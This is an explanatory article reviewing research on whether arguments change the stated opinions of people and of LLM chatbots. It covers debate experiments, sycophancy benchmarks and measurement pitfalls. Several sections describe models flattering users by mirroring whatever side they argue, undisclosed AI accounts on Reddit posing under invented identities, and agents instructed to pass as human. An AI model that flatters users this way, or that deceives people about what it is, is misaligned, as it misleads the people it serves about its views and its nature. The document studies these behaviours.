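# Opinion change when people and AI systems argue

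## What counts as a change of opinion in a person or a chatbot?

Researchers study whether an argument between a person and an AI system can change the opinion of either. The AI is nearly always a large language model (LLM), a system trained on text to produce replies. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok are built on LLMs. People ask these chatbots about politics, science and morals in private, and bring them into arguments with strangers on social media. Some experiments test whether an AI can persuade a person, and others test whether a person can argue an AI out of its first answer.

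A person has an opinion before the conversation and still has one afterwards, whether or not it has changed. A chatbot's opinion is observable only in the text it produces, which depends heavily on how the question is asked.

### How an LLM produces a reply

Developers begin training an LLM by feeding it an enormous quantity of text and adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions of the next token (a word or fragment of a word). This stage is called pre-training. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) compare the resulting model to an author. (All three work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.) To continue a story about two rivals for a job, or a thread on a web forum, the model has to represent what each participant wants and thinks. It can continue a sermon against abortion or a leaflet defending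 it, and there is no special reason to treat either as the model's own view.

Developers narrow this down in post-training, when they train the model further on examples of good conversations and use ratings of its replies to reinforce some kinds of answer over others. Marks and colleagues think of the result as a single refined character, the Assistant, whose lines the LLM writes. The ratings can also teach a model to agree with whatever its user appears to believe, a tendency known as sycophancy. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to raters, who enjoy hearing that they are right.

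When someone sends a message, the chatbot application assembles one long text. It contains the system prompt, which is a set of instructions from whoever runs the service that the user usually never sees, and the whole conversation so far, ending with the new message. The model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens. The system draws one of them, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the reply is complete. On the next turn, the application sends everything through again.

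A good argument in the third message becomes part of the text from which the model predicts its next reply, and it may alter that reply a great deal, but the model's parameters don't change. The answer key to a quiz in *PatchLens* (2026), a project on explaining LLMs to non-experts, includes the point that the application supplies the earlier text and the model itself is the same from one conversation to the next. A new chat won't contain the argument unless the service keeps a memory of past chats and inserts it. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that people talk to a virtual entity tied to the thread of a conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. On that view, someone who changes a chatbot's opinion has persuaded only the entity in that thread.

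### Default answers, assigned stances and concessions

A model's default answer is the position it gives when nobody has told it which side to take. This answer is hard to elicit. Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* that most assistants answer a direct question about abortion with some variant of "I don't hold personal opinions". A multiple-choice survey forces the model to choose, but it then records a preference that the model would not have given a real user.

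Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, forced six current models to pick a side on 220 contested questions, then compared the picks with what the same models did in ordinary use. They asked each question six times because tokens are drawn at random and a single answer may be a fluke. In 13 of the 1,320 pairings of model and question, the answers split evenly, and the researchers treated the model as having no position. When a user asked for help thinking through a public policy issue, Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B both reached no verdict in roughly 88% of replies. But when forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Sonnet on 4%, so a neutral reply doesn't show whether a model has a firm default position.

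An assigned stance is a position that a model is instructed to defend. Pradhan and colleagues also asked the six models for the strongest case for a named side. All of them argued for either side on request, with almost no trace of their own pick, and their arguments averaged 3.87 on a scale where 4 means following the request completely. A debate bot's vigorous defence of rent control therefore doesn't show what the same model would answer by default. An assigned stance doesn't always last. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), a study of models talking to each other, a GPT model assigned to oppose drifted towards support over the dialogue, while Grok stayed strongly supportive throughout. Without assigned roles, the models settled at levels of agreement that varied by model.

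A model may also concede ground late in a chat after someone has argued with it. Nogueira and colleagues print a real example in which a simulated user, played by a second LLM, argued for decriminalising abortion. By the fourth turn, Claude Opus 4.6 had called the user's case strong and announced "I'll stop playing devil's advocate". The argument may not have changed the model's opinion, though. In a parallel conversation, where the simulated user held the same view but only kept asking for an opinion, the model also began with arguments on several sides and ended by favouring decriminalisation. One transcript can't show whether the argument persuaded the model, the pressure brought out a default view, or the model was agreeing with the user. The researchers therefore repeat every topic with a user who argues the opposite and another who is undecided. If the final verdict changes with the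 user, it reflects the user's position rather than a stable one of the model's.

How large a shift counts as a change of opinion depends on the definition used. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) uses "flip" in its scoring instructions only for a major reversal, such as arguing the opposite of the first position or adopting the user's. A model that concedes a point but keeps defending its original view counts as having held its stance. This rule is sensible when the model starts with a clear position, but it works less well when the model starts by laying out both sides, because there is no clear position to reverse.

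### Stated opinions without a theory of belief

These measurements record stated opinions, the positions a person or a model expresses when asked or while arguing, so they don't depend on whether an LLM believes anything. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) also measures stated opinions, although its title refers to beliefs. It describes asking a model to rate its agreement from 0 to 100, giving it a task, and asking again, with a separate test of whether its actions shift too. Surveys of people work in much the same way, since they record the box a respondent ticks.

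Chalmers says a system "quasi-believes" something if its behaviour can be interpreted as believing it, whether or not the system really believes it. Marks and colleagues instead attribute beliefs to the Assistant character, much as a reader attributes them to a character in a novel, without attributing them to the LLM that writes the character.

Pradhan and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on Ministral 14B. On policy questions, the model's replies followed the user's lean almost perfectly, yet the probe could identify the side the model picked under forced choice with an accuracy of 0.88, against a baseline of 0.53. This doesn't establish that the model has beliefs, but it does mean that a model's stated opinion can change while an internal signal of its default stays readable. A study that measures only replies should therefore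 claim only a change in replies.

### Where people meet AI in argument

The most common setting is probably a private conversation between one user and one chatbot assistant. The user picks the subject, and any disagreement often comes up while the user is asking for advice.

A declared debate bot differs in that somebody has given the model a side and the person knows that an AI is arguing. Most experiments use this setting. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025), for instance, American adults spent at least ten minutes debating a model instructed to oppose whatever view they had just given.

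A person arguing with an undisclosed AI account doesn't know that an AI is involved. Without telling anyone, researchers from the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments from several accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) covers a complaint by the forum's moderators, who said the accounts' invented identities included a rape victim and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

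Finally, a user can summon a bot into a public thread. On the platform X, anyone who tags Grok gets a reply that the other participants can also read. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, collected 169,137 such exchanges from spring 2025 and found that 79.8% of the prompts came inside an existing thread. *@GrokSet* (2026), also on Grok, describes users calling it in to arbitrate polarised disputes, but Bobek and colleagues classed just 12.5% of prompts as debate and over half as requests for information or verification. These categories may understate how much users are arguing, because "Is this true?", a neutral question in a private chat, is quite pointed when asked underneath an opponent's post.

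The persuadee is the party whose opinion might change, and who that is depends on the setting. In a private chat it can only be the user, but in a thread it may be a bystander who never addressed the bot.

### How researchers measure change in people

Researchers usually measure opinion change with a survey experiment. They recruit participants, normally for pay, and ask them to rate their agreement with a statement before and after a conversation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind project with 10,101 participants, used a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then asked participants to commit to actions, including one with money at stake, to check whether a new rating had any consequences.

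Before-and-after ratings alone can't show that a conversation changed someone's opinion. People give slightly different answers when asked the same question twice, they think the matter over, and some guess what the researchers hope to see. Studies therefore need a control group that answers the same questions without having the conversation. Researchers have to assign participants to the groups at random, because if participants chose for themselves, the people who wanted to argue with a chatbot might be the ones already wavering.

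The study by Jiang and colleagues shows how much a control group can matter. On a five-point scale, participants who debated the standard chatbot moved by an average of 0.87 of a point, while the control group moved by 0.75. The control group moved this much partly because the researchers counted movement in either direction, so random changes added to every group's average instead of cancelling out. The controls also read a written statement against their own view and could search the web. The difference of about 0.12 is therefore an estimate of what the debate added to reading and reflection, which is narrower than the whole effect of meeting a counterargument. Akbulut and colleagues' control group likewise read one-sided information cards.

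An invented example shows the arithmetic. Participants rate a proposal to lower the voting age, from 0 (completely against) to 100 (completely in favour). Half of them, picked at random, talk to a chatbot that argues for it. Both groups start at an average of 50. The treated group ends at 60 and the control group at 51:

(60 − 50) − (51 − 50) = 9

The effect is 9 percentage points. To compare it with a study that used a seven-point scale, researchers divide by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely opinions are spread around the average. If the SD is 30, the effect is 9 ÷ 30 = 0.30 SD. The result depends on which SD a study uses. People's changes within one sitting usually vary less than their opinions do, so dividing by the SD of the changes makes the same shift look bigger.

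An effect of "nine percentage points" is the difference between the two groups' average movement on the scale, which doesn't show how many people changed sides. Suppose half the sample starts at 20 and half at 80, so the average is 50 and the SD is 30, as before. If everyone in the treated group moves up by ten points and everyone in the control group by one, the effect is 9 points, but no opponent has become a supporter. If instead forty in every hundred people had started at 45, the same ten-point move would have taken all forty past the midpoint. Reading the effect as nine people in a hundred changing sides is right only for a rather special pattern, such as ten in every hundred treated people going from 0 to 100, one in every hundred controls doing the same, and nobody else moving.

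An average shift in opinion doesn't show how many people switched sides, so a study that wants to report side-switching has to count it separately. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, illustrates an average shift of about ten points with a customer who is mildly opposed to beer, chats with the barman, and comes away lukewarm about it but still prefers white wine.

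### Persuasion and manipulation

A 9-point effect also does not show how the persuader, the party trying to change the opinion, brought it about. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, reserves "persuasion" for giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and contrasts it with manipulation, which works by deceiving them. Akbulut and colleagues define persuasion more broadly, as any attempt to change a belief or behaviour. They use "manipulation" for the harmful part of persuasion, which bypasses a person's capacity to reason by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Deception, deliberately causing a false belief, is a special case of manipulation. Their "rational persuasion", which involves open aims, relevant facts, and time to think, is close to what Simon calls persuasion.

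Both versions are hard to apply, which matters more than their difference in vocabulary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats separating manipulation from legitimate influence as a problem in its own right. Opinion ratings alone can't separate them, because a rating may change in response to honest arguments, manipulative ones or a mixture. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call their outcome "persuasive efficacy", and they have to examine the chatbot's messages as well to find manipulation.

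A comment that opens with an invented history of sexual assault clearly deceives its reader about the source, even if every later argument is sound. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) emphasises this kind of concealment, as well as emotional pressure that bypasses scrutiny. Advice is harder to classify. When the models tested by Pradhan and colleagues answered a hypothetical question by criticising the user's position, 85% of the replies did not disclose that the model had a view of its own. The user could inspect and reject each reason, so this looks like persuasion by Simon's test. But it does not meet the standard of open aims, because the user could not know that the selection of reasons leaned towards the model's default answer.

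## Who changes position when people and bots debate each other?

Most research on persuasion records the opinion of only one party, as Siahkamari, Nguyen and MacNeil (2026) point out in *To Manipulate or Not*. Two experiments have put people and LLMs into live debates and tracked the opinions of both. In each, the LLMs changed position more than the people did, which suggests that LLMs are easier to persuade than people are. But both research teams told at least some of their models that they could change position, and the second experiment's main result probably understates how much its human participants changed theirs.

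### Changing sides in a game about diets

For *Testing the limits of large language models in debating humans*, Flamino, Modi and colleagues (2025) ran 37 one-hour games at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State. Each game had six players, who were all students, all LLM agents, or three of each. Players chose which of four diets (vegan, vegetarian, pescatarian or omnivorous) best balanced nutrition and climate impact, then paired off for private text chats. After each chat, both players chose a diet again and rated how confident their partner had seemed. The researchers chose diet because they wanted a topic with real consequences that wouldn't provoke entrenched party loyalties.

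A player earned one point for converting someone and three for being in the largest camp at the end, so giving in and joining that camp could earn more points than persuading someone. The two top scorers received $20 instead of $10.

The students learned about the agents only after the game. To pass as human, the agents opened with ready-made greetings, broke their replies into short messages and paused between them as if typing, according to a longer preprint of the paper (Flamino, Modi and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4 or Llama 2, both released in 2023, supplied the text. Still, fourteen students, in 9 of the 17 mixed games, identified an agent during a chat, in some cases because it had greeted them again halfway through or argued against itself.

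In every completed chat, each of the two players had one chance to change diet. The table counts any change, whether or not it was to the partner's choice.

| Player | Partner | Chances to change | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Student, all-human games | 250 | 32 | 12.8% |
| Student | Student, mixed games | 45 | 7 | 15.6% |
| Student | Agent | 134 | 4 | 3.0% |
| Agent | Student | 134 | 43 | 32.1% |
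| Agent | Agent, mixed games | 148 | 38 | 25.7% |
| Agent | Agent, all-agent games | 572 | 114 | 19.9% |

In the same 134 chats, agents changed their minds 43 times and students four times. Students changed diet more often after talking to each other, about one time in eight. Agents also changed diet after a fifth to a quarter of their chats with other agents. Much of their movement therefore seems to reflect a general readiness to switch.

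The researchers summarise these results as odds, the number of changes for every non-change. Their statistical model, which allows for the same player appearing in several chats, estimates odds of 0.12 for a student talking to a student and 0.02 for a student talking to an agent, a ratio of 0.16. Inverting that ratio gives the paper's claim that agents were about six times less likely than humans to change a human's mind. This multiple applies to the odds; the shares in the table, 12.8% and 3.0%, differ by a factor of about four. Four changes are also very few for a reliable estimate. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.04 to 0.47, so the true disadvantage could be anything from twofold to twenty-fivefold. For agents talking to students, the ratio is 2.99, with an interval from 1.52 to 5.99.

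Differences in who started the chats might have distorted the comparison. Students started 92 of the 134 chats with agents, and in the all-human games, players changed diet less often when they started a chat (9 of 123 times) than when they accepted one (23 of 127). But at those rates, students would still have changed diet in about 10.7% of their chats with agents.

Students also rated the agents as less confident. The odds of a higher confidence rating were 1.8 times as great for a fellow student as for an agent, although the interval starts at 1.03, just above the value of 1 that would mean no difference. The researchers scored "not enough info" as zero, below "not very confident", so a partner who was hard to read counted as unconfident. The exit survey gave a similar but less ambiguous result. When asked who had been least convincing, students from the mixed games named 31 agents and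 11 humans. But apparent confidence can't explain the agents' own behaviour, because they rated students as far less confident than other agents and still changed diet at least as often after talking to students.

The players were students at a technical university with an average age of 23, and the researchers suggest that such a group may be unusually good at recognising AI. Suspicion could have made the agents less persuasive, but the study had too few students to test this.

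### How far each side moved on a scale

Jiang and colleagues measured smaller shifts than the diet game, in which a student who went from certain to doubtful about veganism during a chat counted as unmoved. They recruited 266 people and gave each of them one of 50 everyday controversies, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. GPT-4o opened by strongly agreeing or strongly disagreeing, whichever opposed the participant's view. In a personalised version, its system prompt also contained the argument the participant had just written and a short description of them. After the debate, the researchers asked the model to rate its own final stance.

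On the five-point scale, the model moved by an average of 1.19 points in the standard debates and 1.48 in the personalised ones. Participants moved by 0.87 and 0.93, neither significantly more than the control group's 0.75. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the debates barely shifted human opinion.

These averages can also hide a real effect because they count movement in either direction. The average is one point whether all participants move one point towards the chatbot, or half move one point towards it and the other half move one point away.

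The same paper also reports the distance between each participant and the opposing side, and this does preserve direction. In the control group it hardly changed, with an estimated average of 3.42 points before and 3.44 after, so the participants' movements must have cancelled out. In the standard debates it fell from 3.46 to 1.71. The model began at one end of the scale and could move only towards the participant, so it accounts for 1.19 points of that fall. The rest has to come from the people:

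(3.46 − 1.71) − 1.19 = 0.56

This is a minimum, because some pairs may have moved past each other. The same calculation for the personalised debates gives about 0.4. Jiang and colleagues don't test this quantity, and their published averages don't provide a margin of error for it. Still, by their figures, people who debated the chatbot moved about half a point towards it on average, while people who only read a statement didn't move overall. The model moved further, perhaps twice as far, but "barely shifted" understates how much the humans moved.

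The individual debates fit this reading. Jiang and colleagues report that the model accounted for 62.0% of the convergence in the standard group and 64.3% in the personalised group, excluding debates in which the two sides came no closer. In the 84 standard debates, the model made the larger move in 45, the participant in 23 and neither in 3, while 13 brought no convergence. In the 82 personalised debates, the corresponding counts were 45, 20, 5 and 12. Across both groups, participants made the larger move in about a quarter of debates.

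The evidence that personalisation strengthened the shifts is thin. Jiang and colleagues compare each chatbot group with the control group, but don't compare the two chatbot groups with each other. Their averages and SDs put the difference between 1.19 and 1.48 at about 1.7 standard errors, a little short of the usual threshold for significance, and the difference in human movement is much smaller. The groups differed most strikingly in how many participants moved so far that they and the model swapped sides, with six in the personalised group and only one in the standard group.

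The model's figures have their own weakness, because the model rated itself. Two people and GPT-4.1 judged 50 of the model's closing arguments, and their majority verdict exactly matched the model's own rating in 66% of cases. Siahkamari and colleagues found a similar problem in debates between two AIs. They compared the models' self-ratings with a running score based on whether the models accepted or rejected each argument. The two matched exactly on only about a third of turns.

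### Personal stories and other arguments

Jiang and colleagues describe participants' personal stories as especially likely to change a stance. In a debate about compulsory community service, one participant said they had done the hours because their school required it, then fell in love with volunteering. GPT-4o replied that the story showed how a requirement can spark a passion, and moved towards the participant's side.

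But personal stories had no higher reported success rate than other appeals. The model shifted after 40% of the messages that contained a personal story, 40% of those with an emotional appeal and 41% of those with a logical one. Many messages fit more than one category. The one about volunteering, for example, also answered the model's objections point by point. The labels are also unreliable. GPT-4.1 assigned them, and a researcher who checked a sample of human messages found that 30 of the 61 labels were wrong.

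In the other direction, participants were most likely to call a reply persuasive when the model built it around a personal story, often the participant's own. They didn't always yield to replies they found persuasive, and one participant who rated such a reply well came away more convinced of their original view. People and models may also respond to different things in an argument. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compared the two on real online arguments whose readers had recorded whether a reply changed their view. Novel content and assertive language swayed people more, while LLMs gave more weight to formatting and staying on topic.

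### What the models had permission to do

The system prompt in Jiang and colleagues' experiment assigned GPT-4o a stance and added that it "may evolve your stance based on compelling points the user raises". The participants received no such instruction. A model that moves towards its opponent under that prompt is partly following instructions. The experiment didn't test the prompt without that sentence, so it's unclear how much of the 1.19 points the sentence produced.

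Flamino and colleagues gave each AI agent a stubbornness trait, which for some agents included instructions on how readily to change their opinion. Of the 51 agent seats in the mixed games, 15 went to stubborn agents, which were told to write strong rebuttals and win the other player over "at all costs". Another 14 went to suggestible agents, which were allowed to change their opinion in response to logical arguments or to join the majority. The remaining 22 went to agents with neither instruction. All the agents were told to seek agreement on a single diet rather than a compromise, and the prompt treated ending up in the majority as a success. After each chat, the software showed the agent the transcript and asked whether it should change its opinion. The figure of 43 changes combines all three types of agent and would probably have been different with another mix.

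In the experiment, agents changed diet after 38% of their chats with students in games where all three students took part, but after only 17% in games where one had dropped out. The researchers think this difference could be due to chance.

In a smaller project, *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, de Wynter and Yuan (2025) gave GPT-4 Turbo formal debating rules. Their first version challenged people on almost every statement, so they limited its questions and wrote rules for when it should concede. After 28 debates with the finished bot, 11% of participants said they had changed their minds. The paper reports 3% for ten debates with ordinary ChatGPT, which is hard to reconcile with so few people. De Wynter and Yuan didn't measure whether the bot's position changed.

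The pattern can reverse when a model is firmly assigned a position to defend. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which LLMs argued for either the true or the false answer to a question. Across 290 first trials, the models succeeded 82% of the time when arguing for true answers and 60% when arguing for false ones, and they conceded in no more than about 4% of conversations. These questions had correct answers, unlike disputes over community service, and people may defer to a chatbot on facts when they wouldn't on values. Still, the results clearly contradict a general rule that bots yield and people don't. Much larger experiments on political opinions have also found that people change their positions, and tests with simulated users show that some models hold their default answers far more firmly than others.

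### Newer models and mixed groups

GPT-4, Llama 2 and GPT-4o are all old models now, and models differ in how readily they change position, even in identical debates. Siahkamari and colleagues staged 480 debates about the causes of climate change between two AIs, using GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. In each debate, one AI was told what position to take and the other was not. Without an assigned position, Luna moved by an average of 0.11 points or less on a seven-point scale, whichever model it faced. Gemini moved by 0.63 points against another copy of itself and 0.93 against Luna, in both cases away from the view that human activity is the main cause. Two copies of Luna ended up closer together after debating, while Luna and Gemini ended up further apart. Explicitly telling an AI to manipulate and persuade had no consistent effect.

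No study of live debates with people has yet repeated the two-sided measurement with models of that generation. The closest study used a cooperative game. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people and agents describe the same abstract shape over 40 rounds, paired at random each time, and measured how far each side adopted the other's way of describing it. When agents made up an eighth of the group, they seemed to move towards the humans more than the humans moved towards them, but with only three agents the difference could be due to chance. When agents made up a third or more, the humans moved significantly further.

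The people and agents in the game were describing shapes, so they had no opinions to defend. Still, the result raises the possibility that which side gives way depends partly on how many others already use the same words. One-to-one debates can't test this. Instructions also mattered. In groups that were one-third agents, telling the agents to stick to their own descriptions more than doubled their influence on the ideas in the final wording, relative to their influence on its vocabulary, but left the group further from agreement.

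## How firmly do AI models hold a stated opinion under argument?

Most models that researchers have tested don't hold a stated opinion very firmly. If a user keeps arguing for one side of a contested question, the typical model ends up on that side, whichever side it is. A few models resist, and models are generally firmer about settled science than about politics. Unlike the live debates with people, most of the tests below don't give the model permission to change its position, and many use simulated users.

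### Why a model gives way

Part of the explanation is that raters like agreement, and post-training passes this preference on to the model. Developers usually train a second model, a preference model, to predict the ratings, because it can score far more replies than people could read. If it also learns to favour agreement, training reinforces agreeable replies on every subject. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy over several turns of conversation, cites earlier research that found that both people and preference models favour agreement. It also cites evidence that a little extra training on synthetic examples reduces sycophancy, so the tendency isn't fixed in LLMs.

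Approval-seeking is easiest to see when a model's verdict changes with its audience. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compares seven models' independent judgments of moral disputes and unpopular opinions with their direct answers to the user. The direct answers were more agreeable or more non-committal. In the moral disputes, all seven models switched from a verdict against the user to one in the user's favour more often than the reverse.

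Models also change their answers because they predict each reply from everything in the conversation so far, and this would happen even if no rater had ever rewarded agreement. After four messages in favour of legal euthanasia, with the model's partial concessions in between, a fifth reply that concedes the case is a likely continuation. Kaur (2025), in *Echoes of Agreement*, gave four older models a single argument for or against each of the 62 propositions in the Political Compass Test, a well-known political quiz. On a scale from −2 to 2, Mistral's average answer went from −0.3 to 0.46 after supporting arguments and to −0.54 after refuting ones. The models barely changed their answers on whether their "race" was superior to others, but they readily changed them on whether punishment should matter more than rehabilitation.

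Kaur describes these shifts as sycophantic. But the prompt only gave an argument, without saying that the user believed it, so the added text may explain the results as much as sycophancy does. A real argument with a chatbot combines both influences.

### Why a concession stays in one conversation

Winning an argument with a chatbot normally changes nothing outside that chat. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* writes the shift as

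p(y | x, ∅) → p(y | x, c)

Here y is the model's answer to a question x. On the left of the arrow, the model answers with nothing before the question. On the right, it answers after some accumulated context c, such as ten rounds of debate. The model's weights (its parameters) are the same on both sides, so anyone else who asks x in the meantime gets an answer drawn from the original probabilities.

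For this reason, the same model can concede to a supporter of abortion rights in one chat and to an opponent in another at the same time.

There are two main exceptions. The first is memory of past chats. The same paper warns that a model's stance might drift as the stored history grows, but its experiments measured answers immediately after the context had built up, so they don't show how long a shift lasts. The second is further training by developers, on conversations or anything else, which changes the model's weights and the answers everyone receives.

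### Thirteen models and users on opposite sides

Nogueira and colleagues looked systematically for these opposite concessions. They wrote 38 claims, including one that abortion should be decriminalised in Brazil, and ran every conversation in Brazilian Portuguese. Fifteen claims concern political values, eleven the Brazilian economy, six philosophy and six settled science. Claude Opus 4.6 played the user for five turns, either supporting the claim, opposing it or undecided.

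Each of these users had two versions. In the direct version, the user kept asking for the assistant's opinion and finally insisted that it choose. In the debate version, the user never asked for an opinion but argued increasingly forcefully, using data and examples. Each of the 13 assistants had 228 conversations. A separate LLM, Qwen3.5-397B, classified the assistant's last reply in each conversation as agreement with the claim, disagreement, a neutral answer or a refusal.

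The researchers counted a topic as mirrored if the model agreed with the claim when talking to the user who supported it and disagreed when talking to the user who opposed it. They counted the model as having its own position if it gave all three users the same verdict, or if it gave two of them the same verdict and stayed neutral or refused to answer with the third.

| Model | Topics mirrored, direct | Topics mirrored, debate | Own position, debate |
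|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5% | 8% | 61% |
| Kimi K2 | 32% | 24% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24% | 37% | 55% |
| Grok 4.2 | 45% | 63% | 26% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 53% | 66% | 29% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 76% | 21% |
| Sabiazinho-4 | 50% | 79% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21% | 87% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 61% | 87% | 11% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 79% | 89% | 11% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 66% | 92% | 5% |
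| Sabiá-4 | 61% | 92% | 8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34% | 95% | 3% |

The median model mirrored the user on 19 of 38 topics (50%) in the direct version and 30 (79%) in the debate version. The paper describes this as a two- to threefold increase, which is true of some models, but the median increased by a factor of about 1.6.

The two versions also measure slightly different things. In the debate version, nobody asked the model for its opinion, so the judge inferred its position from whether it conceded, resisted or argued back. A reply that developed the user's argument could count as agreement even if it stated no opinion. The 79% is therefore better evidence of how often models go along with an argument than of how often they would state a new opinion.

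Nogueira and colleagues also had the judge classify every turn in a sample of conversations. In the direct version, the share of replies that matched a partisan user's side rose from 22% on the first turn to 71% on the fifth. In debates it rose from 41% to 78%. Fewer than half of the first replies in debates sided with the user, although they call the effect of debate instant. Not all the matches are concessions, because a model that never changed its mind would agree with exactly one of two opposed users and so would score 50%.

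The user's skill at arguing mattered more when the model had already taken a side. In 55 pairings of model and topic, the model had stayed neutral with an undecided user. A partisan user then argued with it, and won 84% of the conversations when played by Opus 4.6 and 77% when played by Sabiazinho-4, a much weaker model. In another 200 pairings, the model had taken a side with the undecided user, and the partisan argued the opposite. Opus won 71% of these conversations and Sabiazinho-4 won 59%.

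### The models that resisted

Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2 gave up an existing position in only 6% to 27% of these contests, whichever model played the user. Some of those reversals may be due to chance, since about a fifth of verdicts changed when the researchers reran the same conversation.

On about eight of the 38 debate topics, Haiku opposed whichever user it was talking to, arguing against the claim with a user who supported it and for the claim with a user who opposed it. This is a kind of resistance, but it doesn't show a stable opinion any more than mirroring the user would. On 23 topics, however, both Haiku and Kimi K2 kept to one position across users.

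Nogueira and colleagues attribute the resistance to training. This is plausible, but they compared finished products and didn't vary the training. Huang, Kwak and An (2026) did vary it in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, using six older models and yes-or-no questions about general facts, medicine and hate speech. Persuasive messages argued for the wrong answer over several turns. After each message, the researchers asked the original question again, but kept this check out of the chat history so that it couldn't influence later turns. Llama 3.2-3B, the smallest model, typically switched its answer after the first message.

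They then trained models on examples of successful persuasion. After this training, GPT-4o-mini resisted 98.6% of the time, and Mistral 7B improved from 35.7% to 79.3%. The Llama models stayed below 14%, even after training on their own failures. Larger models were not reliably more resistant. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters resisted in 49% of cases on average, compared with 33% for the 72-billion-parameter version.

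### Abortion and climate change

In Nogueira and colleagues' results, models responded differently on a contested value than on a scientific finding. When users asked for an opinion on decriminalising abortion, Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2 favoured it and Grok 4.2 opposed it, whichever side the user took. When users argued, most models mirrored them, and Opus and Grok no longer held fixed positions. Kimi K2 and Haiku 4.5 still favoured decriminalisation.

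In the direct version, 12 of the 13 models affirmed the consensus that human activity causes climate change, with Llama 4 Maverick the exception. In debate, some of the 12 defended the science to a user who accepted it but conceded to one who denied it. This was less common than on abortion. At least five of the nine large models changed category between the two versions on 15 topics, which include abortion but not climate change.

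Llama 4 Maverick mirrored the user on 36 of the 38 debate topics, so it must have done so on at least four of the six scientific claims. The result for a single topic rests on only three conversations in each version, however, and the researchers suggest an error margin of about 20% at that level, so the contrast between abortion and climate change is more reliable than any one model's result on either.

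### Replaying debates between people

In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) tested four open models from the Qwen and Llama families on real arguments and got very different results. They took 5,376 debates on politics and economics from Debate.org, a website where two people argued over several rounds and readers voted for a winner. They gave the model one debater's messages as though that person were talking to it. They kept the first message word for word and lightly edited the later ones to address the model instead of the original opponent.

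In their final replies, the models challenged the user's argument in 62.8% of conversations, qualified it in 15.8%, accepted it in 20.7%, and went further than the user in 0.7%. In some of the 20.7%, the model presumably agreed with the user from the start and didn't change sides. The 62.8% doesn't measure how firmly models hold their opinions, because a model can challenge a bad argument for a conclusion it shares.

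### Why the models yielded in one study and mostly resisted in the other

The two teams tested different models, but that probably isn't the main reason for the gap. Qwen3.5 and Llama 4 Maverick, newer models from the two families the other team tested, were among the most easily swayed in Nogueira and colleagues' debates.

A second experiment by Elbouanani and colleagues is more informative, because it kept the same four models but replaced the human messages with simulated users. Each simulated user had a political outlook and instructions to defend its position for five turns, pressing harder when the model resisted. The models accepted or amplified the user's argument in 54.5% of final replies, compared with 21.4% for the replayed debaters. The two experiments also used different propositions, so the comparison is imperfect. The political mix of the users can't explain the rise, because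 the models were least receptive to the radical right, which made up 2.7% of the Debate.org users but about a fifth of the simulated ones.

Pressure seems to explain much of the difference. A simulated user reads each reply and presses the model on whatever it has just conceded or disputed. The Debate.org writers were answering another person years earlier, so their messages might move on to a new point or rebut something the model never wrote. Their conversations were also shorter, averaging about three messages, and only 362 of the 7,075 reached a fifth turn. Nogueira and colleagues' simulated users kept pressing for all five turns, and by the end the results look much more like those from the simulated users here.

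Better arguing may also contribute, but apparently not much. In another set of simulated debates, the models adopted the arguments of expert-sounding users 51% of the time and those of users who seemed to know little 41% of the time.

### Left-leaning arguments had more success

Elbouanani and colleagues estimate that the four models were 7.6 percentage points more likely to adopt an argument from a left-wing Debate.org user than from a right-wing one, after allowing for differences such as how far the user's position was from the model's first answer. The gap remained when both debaters appeared in one conversation. The model's answers favored the left-wing participant in 61% of eligible comparisons and the right-wing one in 33%. The human readers' votes were split much more evenly between the two sides.

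One possible explanation is that the models already leaned left and accepted arguments they agreed with. To test this, the researchers gave users of every outlook arguments for both sides of each proposition. For instance, a left-wing user might oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, and a right-wing user because it extends the power of the state. The conclusion mattered a great deal, as by the last turn the models had adopted 68% of arguments for progressive positions and 27% of those for conservative ones. But among arguments for the same position, left-wing reasoning still had an advantage of 13.6 points over right-wing reasoning.

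This result isn't enough to show prejudice against right-wing people. The users in this experiment gave different reasons, and the models may have found some of them better or more familiar. Human reviewers checked the arguments for comparable quality, which makes a large difference less likely but can't rule out a small one.

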